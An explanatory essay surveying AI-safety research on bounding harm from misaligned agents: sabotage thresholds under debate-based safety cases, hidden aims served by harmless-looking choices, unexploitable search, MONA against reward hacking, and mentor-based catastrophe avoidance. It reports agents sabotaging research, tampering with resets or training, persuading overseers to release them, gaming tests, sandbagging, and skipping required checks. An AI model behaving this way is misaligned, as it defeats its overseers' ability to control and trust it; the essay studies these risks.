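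In this argument, the error rate ε is the share of the agent's actions that are bad, n is the number of actions in a run, and Z is the smallest number of bad actions that could produce successful sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent is a skilled adversary that coordinates every bad action it can get past the judge, and argue that even then it cannot fit Z of them into one run. This is a threshold model with a buffer of Z − 1 errors, which refills at every reset.

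The sketch leaves the figures open. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1 per cent of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30. The agent then makes ten bad actions per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 is

P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(1000, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(1000 − j), summed over j from 30 to 1,000

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j actions are bad. This comes to about 1 in 5 million. Over five separate runs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 1 in a million. If the resets fail and errors carry over from run to run, the result is very different.

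| Runs whose errors add up | Average number of errors | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| 2 | 20 | 2 per cent |
| 3 | 30 | 52 per cent |
| 4 | 40 | 96 per cent |
| 5 | 50 | 99.9 per cent |

The agent is no worse in the fifth run than in the first. Almost all of the safety in this example comes from the resets.

For harm that comes in degrees, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The error rate ε′ is what remains even if debate training works as intended, and it is slightly lower than ε, the rate the developers allow for during deployment. The first term is Christiano's. The second grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because the agent keeps making uncaught errors at the same rate however long it trains on the same reward. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and again ignoring the constant, the terms are as follows.

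| Decisions (T) | ρk√T | ρε′T | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

Because of the second term, the bound per decision levels off at 0.01 instead of continuing to fall toward zero, so a long deployment no longer makes the average loss negligible.

Where harm has a sharp threshold, counting errors is more informative than this bound. At the power station with a known threshold of 100, ρ is 100 units. If 1 per cent of decisions are errors, the second term alone reaches the value of the whole station after 100 decisions. But the station could not explode that early unless every decision was wrong, and on average the hundredth error would come after 10,000 decisions. Counting errors against Z can therefore show that a setting is safe for a while even when the stake bound suggests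 it is hopeless. This requires knowing Z, or at least a number that is certainly below it.

### Errors that come together

The 1 in 5 million figure assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent misunderstands a research method that comes up in one run in ten. In those runs 5.5 per cent of its actions are bad, and in the others 0.5 per cent, so the average is still 1 per cent. The runs with the misunderstanding have about 55 bad actions each and almost always pass the threshold of 30. The chance that a given run reaches the threshold therefore rises from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 10, but an audit of the average error rate would show no change. The correlation between any two actions in a run is only about 0.02, which would be easy to miss.

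If developers know only that an agent averages ten errors per run, they cannot rule out a 1 in 3 chance of 30 errors in a run, because the agent could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues ask for a probability distribution over the error rate, not just a single figure. This can deal with the problem only if the distribution includes the possibility of a flaw that affects a whole run.

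Correlation can also reduce the danger when the average number of errors is well above the threshold, because bunching the errors leaves more sets of runs below it. If errors carried over for five runs and the misunderstanding affected either all five or none, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 26 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for independent errors. Correlation adds the most danger when the average is far below the threshold, so the safety margin looks large.

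There is good evidence that AI systems make correlated errors, especially copies of the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of one model both failed on 90.0 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. Using a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons, but one of the models was also weaker, so the experiment could not show whether the reduction came from a different way of working or a difference in ability. Also switching vendors did not reduce the association significantly further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

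This matters for the final safeguard in the sketch, where a "checker" version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate misses a false paper 10 per cent of the time, two independent debates would both miss it 1 per cent of the time. With the 90 per cent overlap from the experiment, both would miss it about 9.5 per cent of the time, so the second debate would add very little. The missions in the experiment were not debates, and the overlap between debates may be smaller, but developers would have to measure it before relying on repeated debates.

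Mixing different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a score for the benefit of redundancy rose from 0.27 to 0.44 when five versions of a program came from at least two models instead of one. But the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, no better than the 0.98 of the stronger model alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent, and another in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable. A more capable model may therefore have a lower ε but errors that are more likely to coincide.

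### What could defeat the argument

Buhl and colleagues list several "defeaters", possibilities that would undermine their evidence if true. One is that online training makes the agent more capable during deployment, so that it finds ways to sabotage research with fewer actions. If this lowered the threshold Z from 30 to 15 in the example, the chance of reaching it in one run would rise from 1 in 5 million to about 8 per cent. Counting the agent's errors would not reveal this increase, because the agent would be making no more errors than before.

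Another defeater is subtle sabotage over a long period, through statements that are misleading but not technically false. The judge doesn't catch these statements, so they may not count toward ε. Resets give the agent fewer opportunities to coordinate them. Buhl and colleagues are also working on another method, unexploitable search, to address individually innocuous errors.

Errors might also accumulate across runs. The agent could interfere with the resets, or copies of it could coordinate without exchanging messages, because they are the same system and each may work out what the others will do. Even if neither happens, resets clear the datacentre but not the papers already released from it, and several papers with the same flaw can look like independent confirmation.

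Finally, the company might not follow its own procedure. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external checks of whether it does. They also note that developers may need evidence that the agent will not disable its own online training.

When UK AISI posted a version of the sketch online, one reader doubted that the arrangement would hold, because the debaters and the simulated judge might together persuade a human to let them out. Marie Buhl, replying as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch and that it underemphasised the chance that the deployment set-up would break down, either through persuasion or because an agent tampered with its training. Buhl called this part a "stop-gap rough picture", which the team had spent less time on because it ultimately hoped to extend the argument to high-stakes settings. Buhl was still somewhat more optimistic than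 the reader that there would be a period in which developers could contain these problems by other means and debate would be important for catching subtler sabotage.

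## Harmless-looking choices that serve one hidden aim

Counting an AI system's errors won't reveal a hidden aim if each choice that serves the aim is acceptable on its own. Suppose a local newspaper receives two equally good letters every day about a planned bypass, one for it and one against, and an AI system chooses which to print. An editor scores each choice by the quality of the letter, so either choice gets full marks. If the system secretly favours the bypass, it can print 100 supporting letters in 100 days without the editor finding a mistake in any of its choices.

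The harm comes from the pattern of choices. Let D be the number of printed letters for the bypass minus the number against, and suppose the harm to public debate is D²/100. A system that chooses by coin toss each day does an average of 1 unit of harm over the 100 days, because D² averages 100. The biased system does 100 units. If coin-tossing counts as aligned behaviour, the loss under Christiano's accounting is zero for the first biased choice and 0.02 for the second, rising steadily to 1.98 for the hundredth. These losses add up to 99 units, exactly the extra harm. But the editor scores only quality and records a loss of zero every day. Further training on those scores won't correct the bias, because both letters earn the same reward.

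### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. Their work at the UK AI Security Institute supplements the safety case based on debate. Debate aims to make a system's answers honest but leaves open which honest answer it gives. In their example, an AI adviser gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically omits things the researchers have overlooked.

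Formally, x is a task drawn from some distribution, y is an output, and R(x, y) is the visible reward, a number between 0 and 1. Finding the best possible output is usually infeasible, so the benchmark is an agent A* whose average reward is near-optimal. A misaligned agent also has a secret reward function S, and tries to score highly on it while keeping its average visible reward within a small margin ε of A*'s. In the newspaper example, R is the quality of the letter and S is the number of letters in favour of the bypass.

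The margin gives the agent some freedom even when answers are not exactly tied. If ε is 0.01, the agent can give up 100 units of visible reward over 10,000 tasks, which is enough to fail 100 of them completely.

Pfau and Irving also state the problem without mentioning S, by asking how much information unrelated to the task an agent's choices can carry. A choice among eight equally good answers can carry three bits. They argue that if the choices can carry very little of this information, the agent will find it hard to use them to pursue any other aim.

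Choosing at random among equally good outputs would solve the problem, and some training methods already reward randomness. GFlowNets, for example, are trained to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. But Pfau and Irving think that finding the optimum is probably intractable in most cases, and that an agent that falls short of it can become more random in ways that don't matter. A programmer could choose variable names at random and still make every important decision the same way.

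### A game that penalises habits

They instead propose a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are Alice, the agent that does the task, and Bob, a second AI system.

1. Bob sees the task and chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil". Alice does not see it.
2. Alice chooses an output.
3. If the classifier accepts the output, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier labels it evil, Bob wins if he can produce an output with a similar visible reward that the classifier accepts. Otherwise Alice wins.

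The label doesn't need to have anything to do with real evil. Bob doesn't know S, so he tries to exploit any habit Alice has. If she always prints letters in favour of the bypass, he can win every day with a classifier that accepts only letters against it. The fourth move stops him from winning with an impossible demand, because he has to meet it himself.

Suppose a task has eight equally good answers. Bob does best with a classifier that accepts one of them and rejects the other seven. If Alice chooses uniformly at random, she wins 1 time in 8 whichever answer he accepts. If she instead gives a favourite answer half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, Bob can accept one of those seven, and her chance of winning falls to 1 in 14.

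Pfau and Irving sketch a proof that, with unlimited computing power and a reward of either 0 or 1, the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). In it, Bob singles out one of the high-reward answers at random, and Alice gives each of those answers equally often.

Random choice is safe only if enough of the high-reward outputs are good. Pfau and Irving therefore set a weak goal, that at most half of Alice's outputs be bad, and assume "symmetric solutions", meaning that every bad output has a good output near it with a similar visible reward. If these good outputs are all different, at least half of the high-reward outputs are good, and so are at least half of Alice's outputs.

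Each bad output needs its own good partner, though, and the assumption as worded does not require this. Pfau and Irving give the example of bad outputs that are good ones with removable flaws. A program with ten places where a subtle flaw might or might not occur has 1,024 versions, and only one is clean. Every bad version can be repaired into the clean one, but a uniform random choice among all the versions would produce it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that a finer analysis would have to define "near".

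### Why computing limits matter

The game's ideal equilibrium is also the optimum of the randomness-rewarding methods that Pfau and Irving consider intractable, so the game needs a practical advantage over them. Pfau and Irving hope to gain one by restricting Bob to classifiers defined by short prompts. Such a classifier labels an output evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by randomising the names.

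If short prompts can describe everything relevant to safety, there are far fewer prompts than solutions to consider. A 1,000-digit binary solution has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, but there are only 1,024 ten-digit binary prompts. Pfau and Irving's argument requires the necessary prompt length to grow only with the logarithm of the solution's length, which is an assumption about which dangers are easy to describe.

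Another standard way to force randomness in theoretical computer science is to have a random function assign k binary digits to every solution and allow only solutions whose digits are all zero. Finding one by trial takes about 2^k attempts, or about a million when k is 20. Pfau and Irving expect k to be in the thousands in practice, so this method would take too many attempts to be useful.

They say it is unclear whether the game works with limited computation and data. The game also creates a new risk, because if Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they may cooperate to keep training from exploring some of the better answers.

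Ordinary training, by contrast, tends to make a model's outputs less varied. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training eight small models with right-or-wrong rewards raised the share of valid outputs to nearly 100 per cent, but their variety collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

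Language models are also bad at choosing randomly when told to. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they chose the likelier letter almost every time. When shown their earlier choices, some models chose letters to make the totals match the stated probabilities. Asked for equal odds, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. With a random number generator, the average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance would produce even if the models followed the stated probabilities perfectly.

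But the models did not always use the generator when they had to choose their own strategy. Foster also had them play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98 per cent of decisions in the symmetric version, but in only 7 per cent after Foster raised one of the prizes. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had learned their habits could have earned 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff. Foster only prompted the models, and training on the game might teach them to randomise. Developers could also pick at random from several candidate answers themselves, but this would not help if the system had already biased the list.

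UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists direct tests of unexploitable search that are still at the planning stage. They include a simple benchmark and a comparison of the main methods, and UK AISI knows of no prior work on either. In the discussion below the original post, the authors said they would be persuaded if a model trained to imitate insecure code quickly returned to a normal rate of vulnerabilities after being trained on the game.

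### Would the game reward bad behaviour?

One reader objected that the game could make a good system worse. If Bob can choose a classifier that rejects harmful outputs, he can probably also choose its opposite, which rejects harmless ones. An Alice who was always good would lose to this second classifier, so training would push her toward being bad about half the time.

The authors replied that in the ideal case they expect nearly all high-reward answers to be good, so a random choice among them would nearly always be good too. The reader pointed out that this relies on the ideal equilibrium, which the restricted classifiers were supposed to make unnecessary. The authors agreed that the restricted game is significantly different, and distinguished three standards of safety. The weakest requires only that Alice's answers cover most of the reasonable possibilities. A stronger one requires that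 she be unable to use her choices on many tasks to serve the same side aim. The strongest requires that harmful outputs be rare, and the authors doubted that the game could achieve this for backdoors in code.

The objection is decisive where each bad output does damage by itself. At the power station, a system that wrongly disabled a safety device in every second decision would run out of devices after about 200 decisions. The objection is much weaker where the harm requires coordination. At the newspaper, printing letters for the bypass half the time is what the editor should want, and it reduces the harm from 100 units to 1. An aim that needs 20 two-way choices to all go its way would succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. Randomness protects less well against an aim that needs only a modest majority, since at least 60 of 100 choices would favour it about 3 per cent of the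 time.

Another objection was that the research adviser was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, rather than exploiting a tie. If an overseer comparing two pieces of advice could recognise the missing point, the advice that included it would score higher. The authors answered that a human-recognisable explanation of the problem may be hard to find, or that each step may look fine to an overseer who can't consider all the steps together. The objector agreed that such cases exist but maintained that the original example was sandbagging. This seems right, and it means that better overseers can reduce the problem by noticing differences between options that had seemed equally good.

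### Staying close to human behaviour

The reader who proposed an alternative would penalise the system for behaving differently from a human. A person takes over partway through a task and continues it as well and as safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the system's distance from that model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard result for the best policy under such a penalty:

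π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model to stay close to and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards have equal exponential factors, so their relative frequency stays the same as in π₀. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives this property. If humans produce a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 tasks, and it scores no better than the good answers, the trained system will also produce it once in 1,000, while the game might produce it half the time.

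The protection weakens if the bad answer scores slightly higher. With an advantage of 0.1, its frequency rises to 0.7 per cent at β = 0.05 and to about 96 per cent at β = 0.01. Developers would therefore need a strong penalty, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the right strength is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the bad behaviour, and that distance from the original model is not directly connected to danger.

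Pfau and Irving's side also favoured such a penalty, but objected that this version needs continuing human work and limits the system to roughly human ability. They were planning for AI research by systems at or above that level. They said they could imagine preferring this version if capable people were cheap to consult.

### Rewarding only foresight that the overseer approves

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses the way training can create a multi-step plan in the first place. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They call it multi-step if at least two of the steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow, so it can strengthen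 a harmless-looking first step because of what that step makes possible. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises r[t] + r[t+1] + … + r[T].
- MONA maximises r[t] + approval[t].

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over afterward, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. This kind of approval is close to Christiano's aligned continuation, with the overseer predicting the value.

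They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and write code that passed it without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

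In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that decisions based on cash flow were right 70 per cent of the time and decisions based on nationality were always right. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher without triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. A model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

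The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could earn more reward by first blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned cheating about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This suggests that MONA works by changing the incentive, not just by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

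Another experiment, on coordination between two bidders in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the bidders tried ways of sharing the wins but never settled on one.

The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each loan summary, the agent again relied on nationality, because it learned to influence the copy. AggreVaTe may have the same problem, since an agent could learn to steer the expert who takes over. Forecasts avoid this, but they have to be good. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it and saw no hacking in the best run, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

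MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. It does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, and it removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning. A system that already has a hidden aim from earlier training may keep it. If the newspaper's editor approves both letters equally, training with MONA does not push against the system's bias. An editor who reviewed the past month's letters could approve whichever one restored the balance, but would first have to realise that letters about the bypass needed counting.

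## Harm that cannot be undone

An editor who discovers after a month that the newspaper has favoured the bypass can still print more letters against it. But if an AI system that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and the plant explodes, the system will make no more decisions there, and no later good work can make up for the loss. The system has to avoid an explosion at every step, so its chance of avoiding one over a whole run is the product of its chances at each step.

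### Multiplying the chances of survival

Suppose each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion, given that none has happened yet. The chance that the plant survives T decisions is then 0.999^T, which is 95 per cent after 50 decisions and 61 per cent after 500.

Adding up small risks overstates the danger, so multiplication is not needed to reveal it.

| Decisions | Risks added together | Actual chance of an explosion |
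|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 500 | 50 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1,000 | 100 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 2,000 | 200 per cent | 86 per cent |

The sum is higher than the true chance of an explosion because it includes the risk of further explosions after the plant has been destroyed. It is never too low, even if the risks vary or depend on earlier events, as long as each one is the risk given that no explosion has happened yet. If an overseer correctly estimates the risk of every decision and stops the system before the total exceeds 1 per cent, the chance of an explosion is at most 1 per cent.

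The additive account uses the wrong target. The goal in online learning is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average per decision falls to zero. Suppose training steadily lowers the risk, so that it is 0.01/√t at decision t. The sum of the risks over T decisions still grows like √T.

| Decisions | Average risk per decision | Chance of an explosion by then |
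|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 540 | 17 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 86 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | over 99.9999 per cent |

This system is almost certain to destroy the plant, even though it is learning well by the usual standard. Christiano's bound does not rule this out either. If each safe decision is worth 1 unit, an explosion at the start loses about T units. The stake bound ρ is therefore about T, and ρk√T is larger than the total value the run could have produced.

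When harm is irreparable, the total risk across all decisions must approach zero, not just the average risk per decision, a requirement theorists call subconstant regret. To keep the chance of an explosion to 1 per cent, the average risk per decision must be about 1 in 50,000 over 500 decisions, but about 1 in 50 million over 500,000.

T here is the planned length of the run, and a system that will make more decisions has to be more careful from the first one. The total risk can therefore shrink as T grows, even though each decision within a run can only add to the risk already taken.

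### Asking a mentor

A system can't safely learn which valves are dangerous by opening them. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that it needs another source of information, and a person who already knows is an obvious one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round t, the agent observes a situation x[t] and either chooses an action y[t] or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action m(x[t]) and takes it.

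The payoff μ[t](x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the regret is

∏ μ[t](x[t], m(x[t])) − ∏ μ[t](x[t], y[t])

If the plant's operator would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an explosion and the system has a 96 per cent chance, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the system asks for help to approach zero, so that it eventually works mostly by itself.

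The agent never observes the payoffs. It cannot tell from an uneventful day at the plant whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

Low regret is little assurance of safety if the mentor is careless. If the mentor has only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding an explosion, even the most reckless system can't have a regret above 0.1. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can provide one, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

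The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation": if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a number L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ[t](x, m(x)) − μ[t](x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If L is 1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, reusing one situation's answer in the other adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

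### Too few questions

These assumptions are not enough by themselves. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows L and sees the whole sequence of situations in advance.

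Their proof divides situations into many narrow bands. Suppose the plant's temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls at random into one of 10,000 bands. In each band, either opening the valve or keeping it shut is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decided which one. The wrong choice is harmless at the edges of a band, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is the maximum that local generalisation allows if L is 1. The operator knows the right choice for every band.

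The system makes a million decisions and may ask 100 questions. These cover at most 100 bands, and in the others the system has to guess and is wrong about half the time. Its average risk of causing an explosion is about 1 in 80,000 per decision, so its chance of avoiding one over the whole run is about 4 in a million.

No decision in this example has a risk above 1 in 20,000, so the plant could easily seem low-stakes. But the risks sum to about 12, so adding them up would have revealed the danger.

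The width of the bands matters. With a million bands, the greatest risk would be 1 in 2 million, and a system that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible harm. The proof therefore uses far fewer bands than the agent has decisions, but more than it has questions.

### When asking works

The bands are hard to learn because they have no pattern. If the operator simply opened the valve above a certain temperature, a few answers would show roughly where the limit was. Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

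- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the greatest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the learner hears the right answer after every guess.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the opponent cannot choose situations exactly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The opponent may choose only a probability distribution over situations, and may not concentrate it too heavily on any small region.

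The operator's temperature rule needs the second condition. The rule's VC dimension is 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep choosing temperatures between the ones the learner already knows about.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and share of questions both approach zero. It starts with a list of candidate policies and gives them equal weight. It then decides when to ask as follows:

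1. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
2. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If the two situations are close enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks and records the answer.

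The agent needs more than a familiar situation to act. If the operator has always kept the valve shut at around this temperature, the agent asks before acting on a proposal to open it.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how harmful each one can be. The results below are for a single dimension with L = 1, and omit constants and logarithms.

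| Decisions | Mistakes | Greatest added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent |

The longer run has ten times as many mistakes but a tenth of the total risk, because the agent requires a closer match before it acts. As a result, it asks many questions, about 100,000 in the shorter run and 32 million in the longer one.

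If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)). Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum of the payoffs as for their product, which supports the point that the difficulty is in making the total shrink, not in using addition.

### No second attempt

The 2024 model evaluates the mentor only in situations the agent has reached, and leaves out the decisions that led there. The measures that count an agent in Hell as a success have the same gap. The 2024 model also includes no goal for the agent except avoiding catastrophe, but a plant also has to produce something.

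Plaut and colleagues' 2025 work on irreversible environments removes the need for a finite number of states and for resetting the environment. It does this by comparing total reward along separate paths, as in their treatment of the agent in Hell.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on resets or on the ability to recover from every error. In experiments in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), methods with resets kept learning as traps in the control tasks became harder to escape. Every method without resets increasingly got stuck, including those designed for safety or for learning how to recover.

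Plaut and colleagues prove their result through three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** They start with an ordinary learner that hears the right answer after every decision. The new learner asks at random, k times on average in T steps, and trains only on those answers. Its regret is at most T/k times what the original learner's bound allows over k steps.
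2. **From few mistakes to little risk.** The agent follows this learner in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. If the learner makes at most R mistakes, and the agent acts only when a recorded situation with the same action is within a distance ε, the total added risk is at most LεR.
3. **From little risk to high reward.** If an algorithm guarantees a total added risk of at most δ, its loss of reward is at most (T + 1)δ, where each step is worth at most 1 unit. This requires a guarantee against catastrophe in general, and not just in one environment. The agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee covers many definitions of catastrophe at once, including ones based on the chance of moving to particular states.

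The last step also connects the two targets, because multiplying a total risk that shrinks toward zero by T gives a loss of reward that grows more slowly than T. Sublinear regret is therefore an acceptable target if a catastrophe counts as the loss of all the reward that would have followed it, but a dangerous one if each catastrophe counts as one more unit of loss.

### How weak the guarantee becomes

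The regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. The regret per step is therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so reducing it tenfold requires 10^(2n+2) times as many steps.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent of T | Regret per step after 1 million steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 1 million |
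| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The greatest possible regret per step is 1, so with 100 dimensions the guarantee rules out almost nothing after a million steps. The same figures apply to the share of steps in which the agent asks, so with 100 dimensions it could be asking 93 per cent of the time.

This happens because of the number of examples needed to cover a space, which grows with the space's dimension. At a spacing of 0.1, ten examples cover a line of length 1, a hundred cover a square and 10¹⁰⁰ cover a hundred-dimensional cube. Irreversibility is not the cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every error is recoverable.

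These figures are upper bounds, so an agent may do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded decisions would help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. Language models start with a huge amount of human text, which may help in a similar way, but the theorem does not cover this case.

### Do language models know what is similar?

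The agent in these theorems must find the nearest recorded situation without error, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Language models can mistakenly treat a high-stakes task as similar to a low-stakes one. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model then wrote itself a note, which it was given in a later session with a simulated high-stakes task. Another model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

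Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1 per cent of cases without notes from an earlier conversation, and in 35 to 81 per cent with them. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Most notes had turned a remark about one task into a standing rule, but bad wording was only part of the problem, because the models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of cases when they received the original conversation instead of a note.

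Good judgement cannot help an agent if a dangerous situation looks exactly like a safe one. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search result mentioned both, the newest Claude and GPT models tested always looked at the second and never cancelled either. When it returned one reservation with no sign of another, the models cancelled it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs.

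Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better by being selective about when it asks. An agent that can read only the same information in both cases will act without asking just as often in one as in the other. It can ask every time, which defeats the purpose of becoming self-sufficient, or its developers can give it a search tool that lists every match.

### Can the mentor be relied on?

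In the theorems, the mentor always answers and accurately reports what it would do. Human users are less consistent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that damaged correct work after users falsely accused them of a mistake. One remedy blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence in the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. In tests with two models, this reduced over-correction by about 72 per cent. An agent that simply trusts its mentor would not have this protection.

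Liaw and Plaut (2025) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that providing a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. Their agent has no mentor but can abstain, which always earns zero. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 unit per round but can lose any amount.

Liaw and Plaut show that caution is necessary in this setting, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't enough if every situation is far from anything familiar. The agent then can't safely find out whether acting is worthwhile, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Their algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results are clearly bad.

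The regret is sublinear if the situations come at random from a fixed source. But the agent has to learn from losses it can survive. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, which is not true of an error that makes a plant explode.

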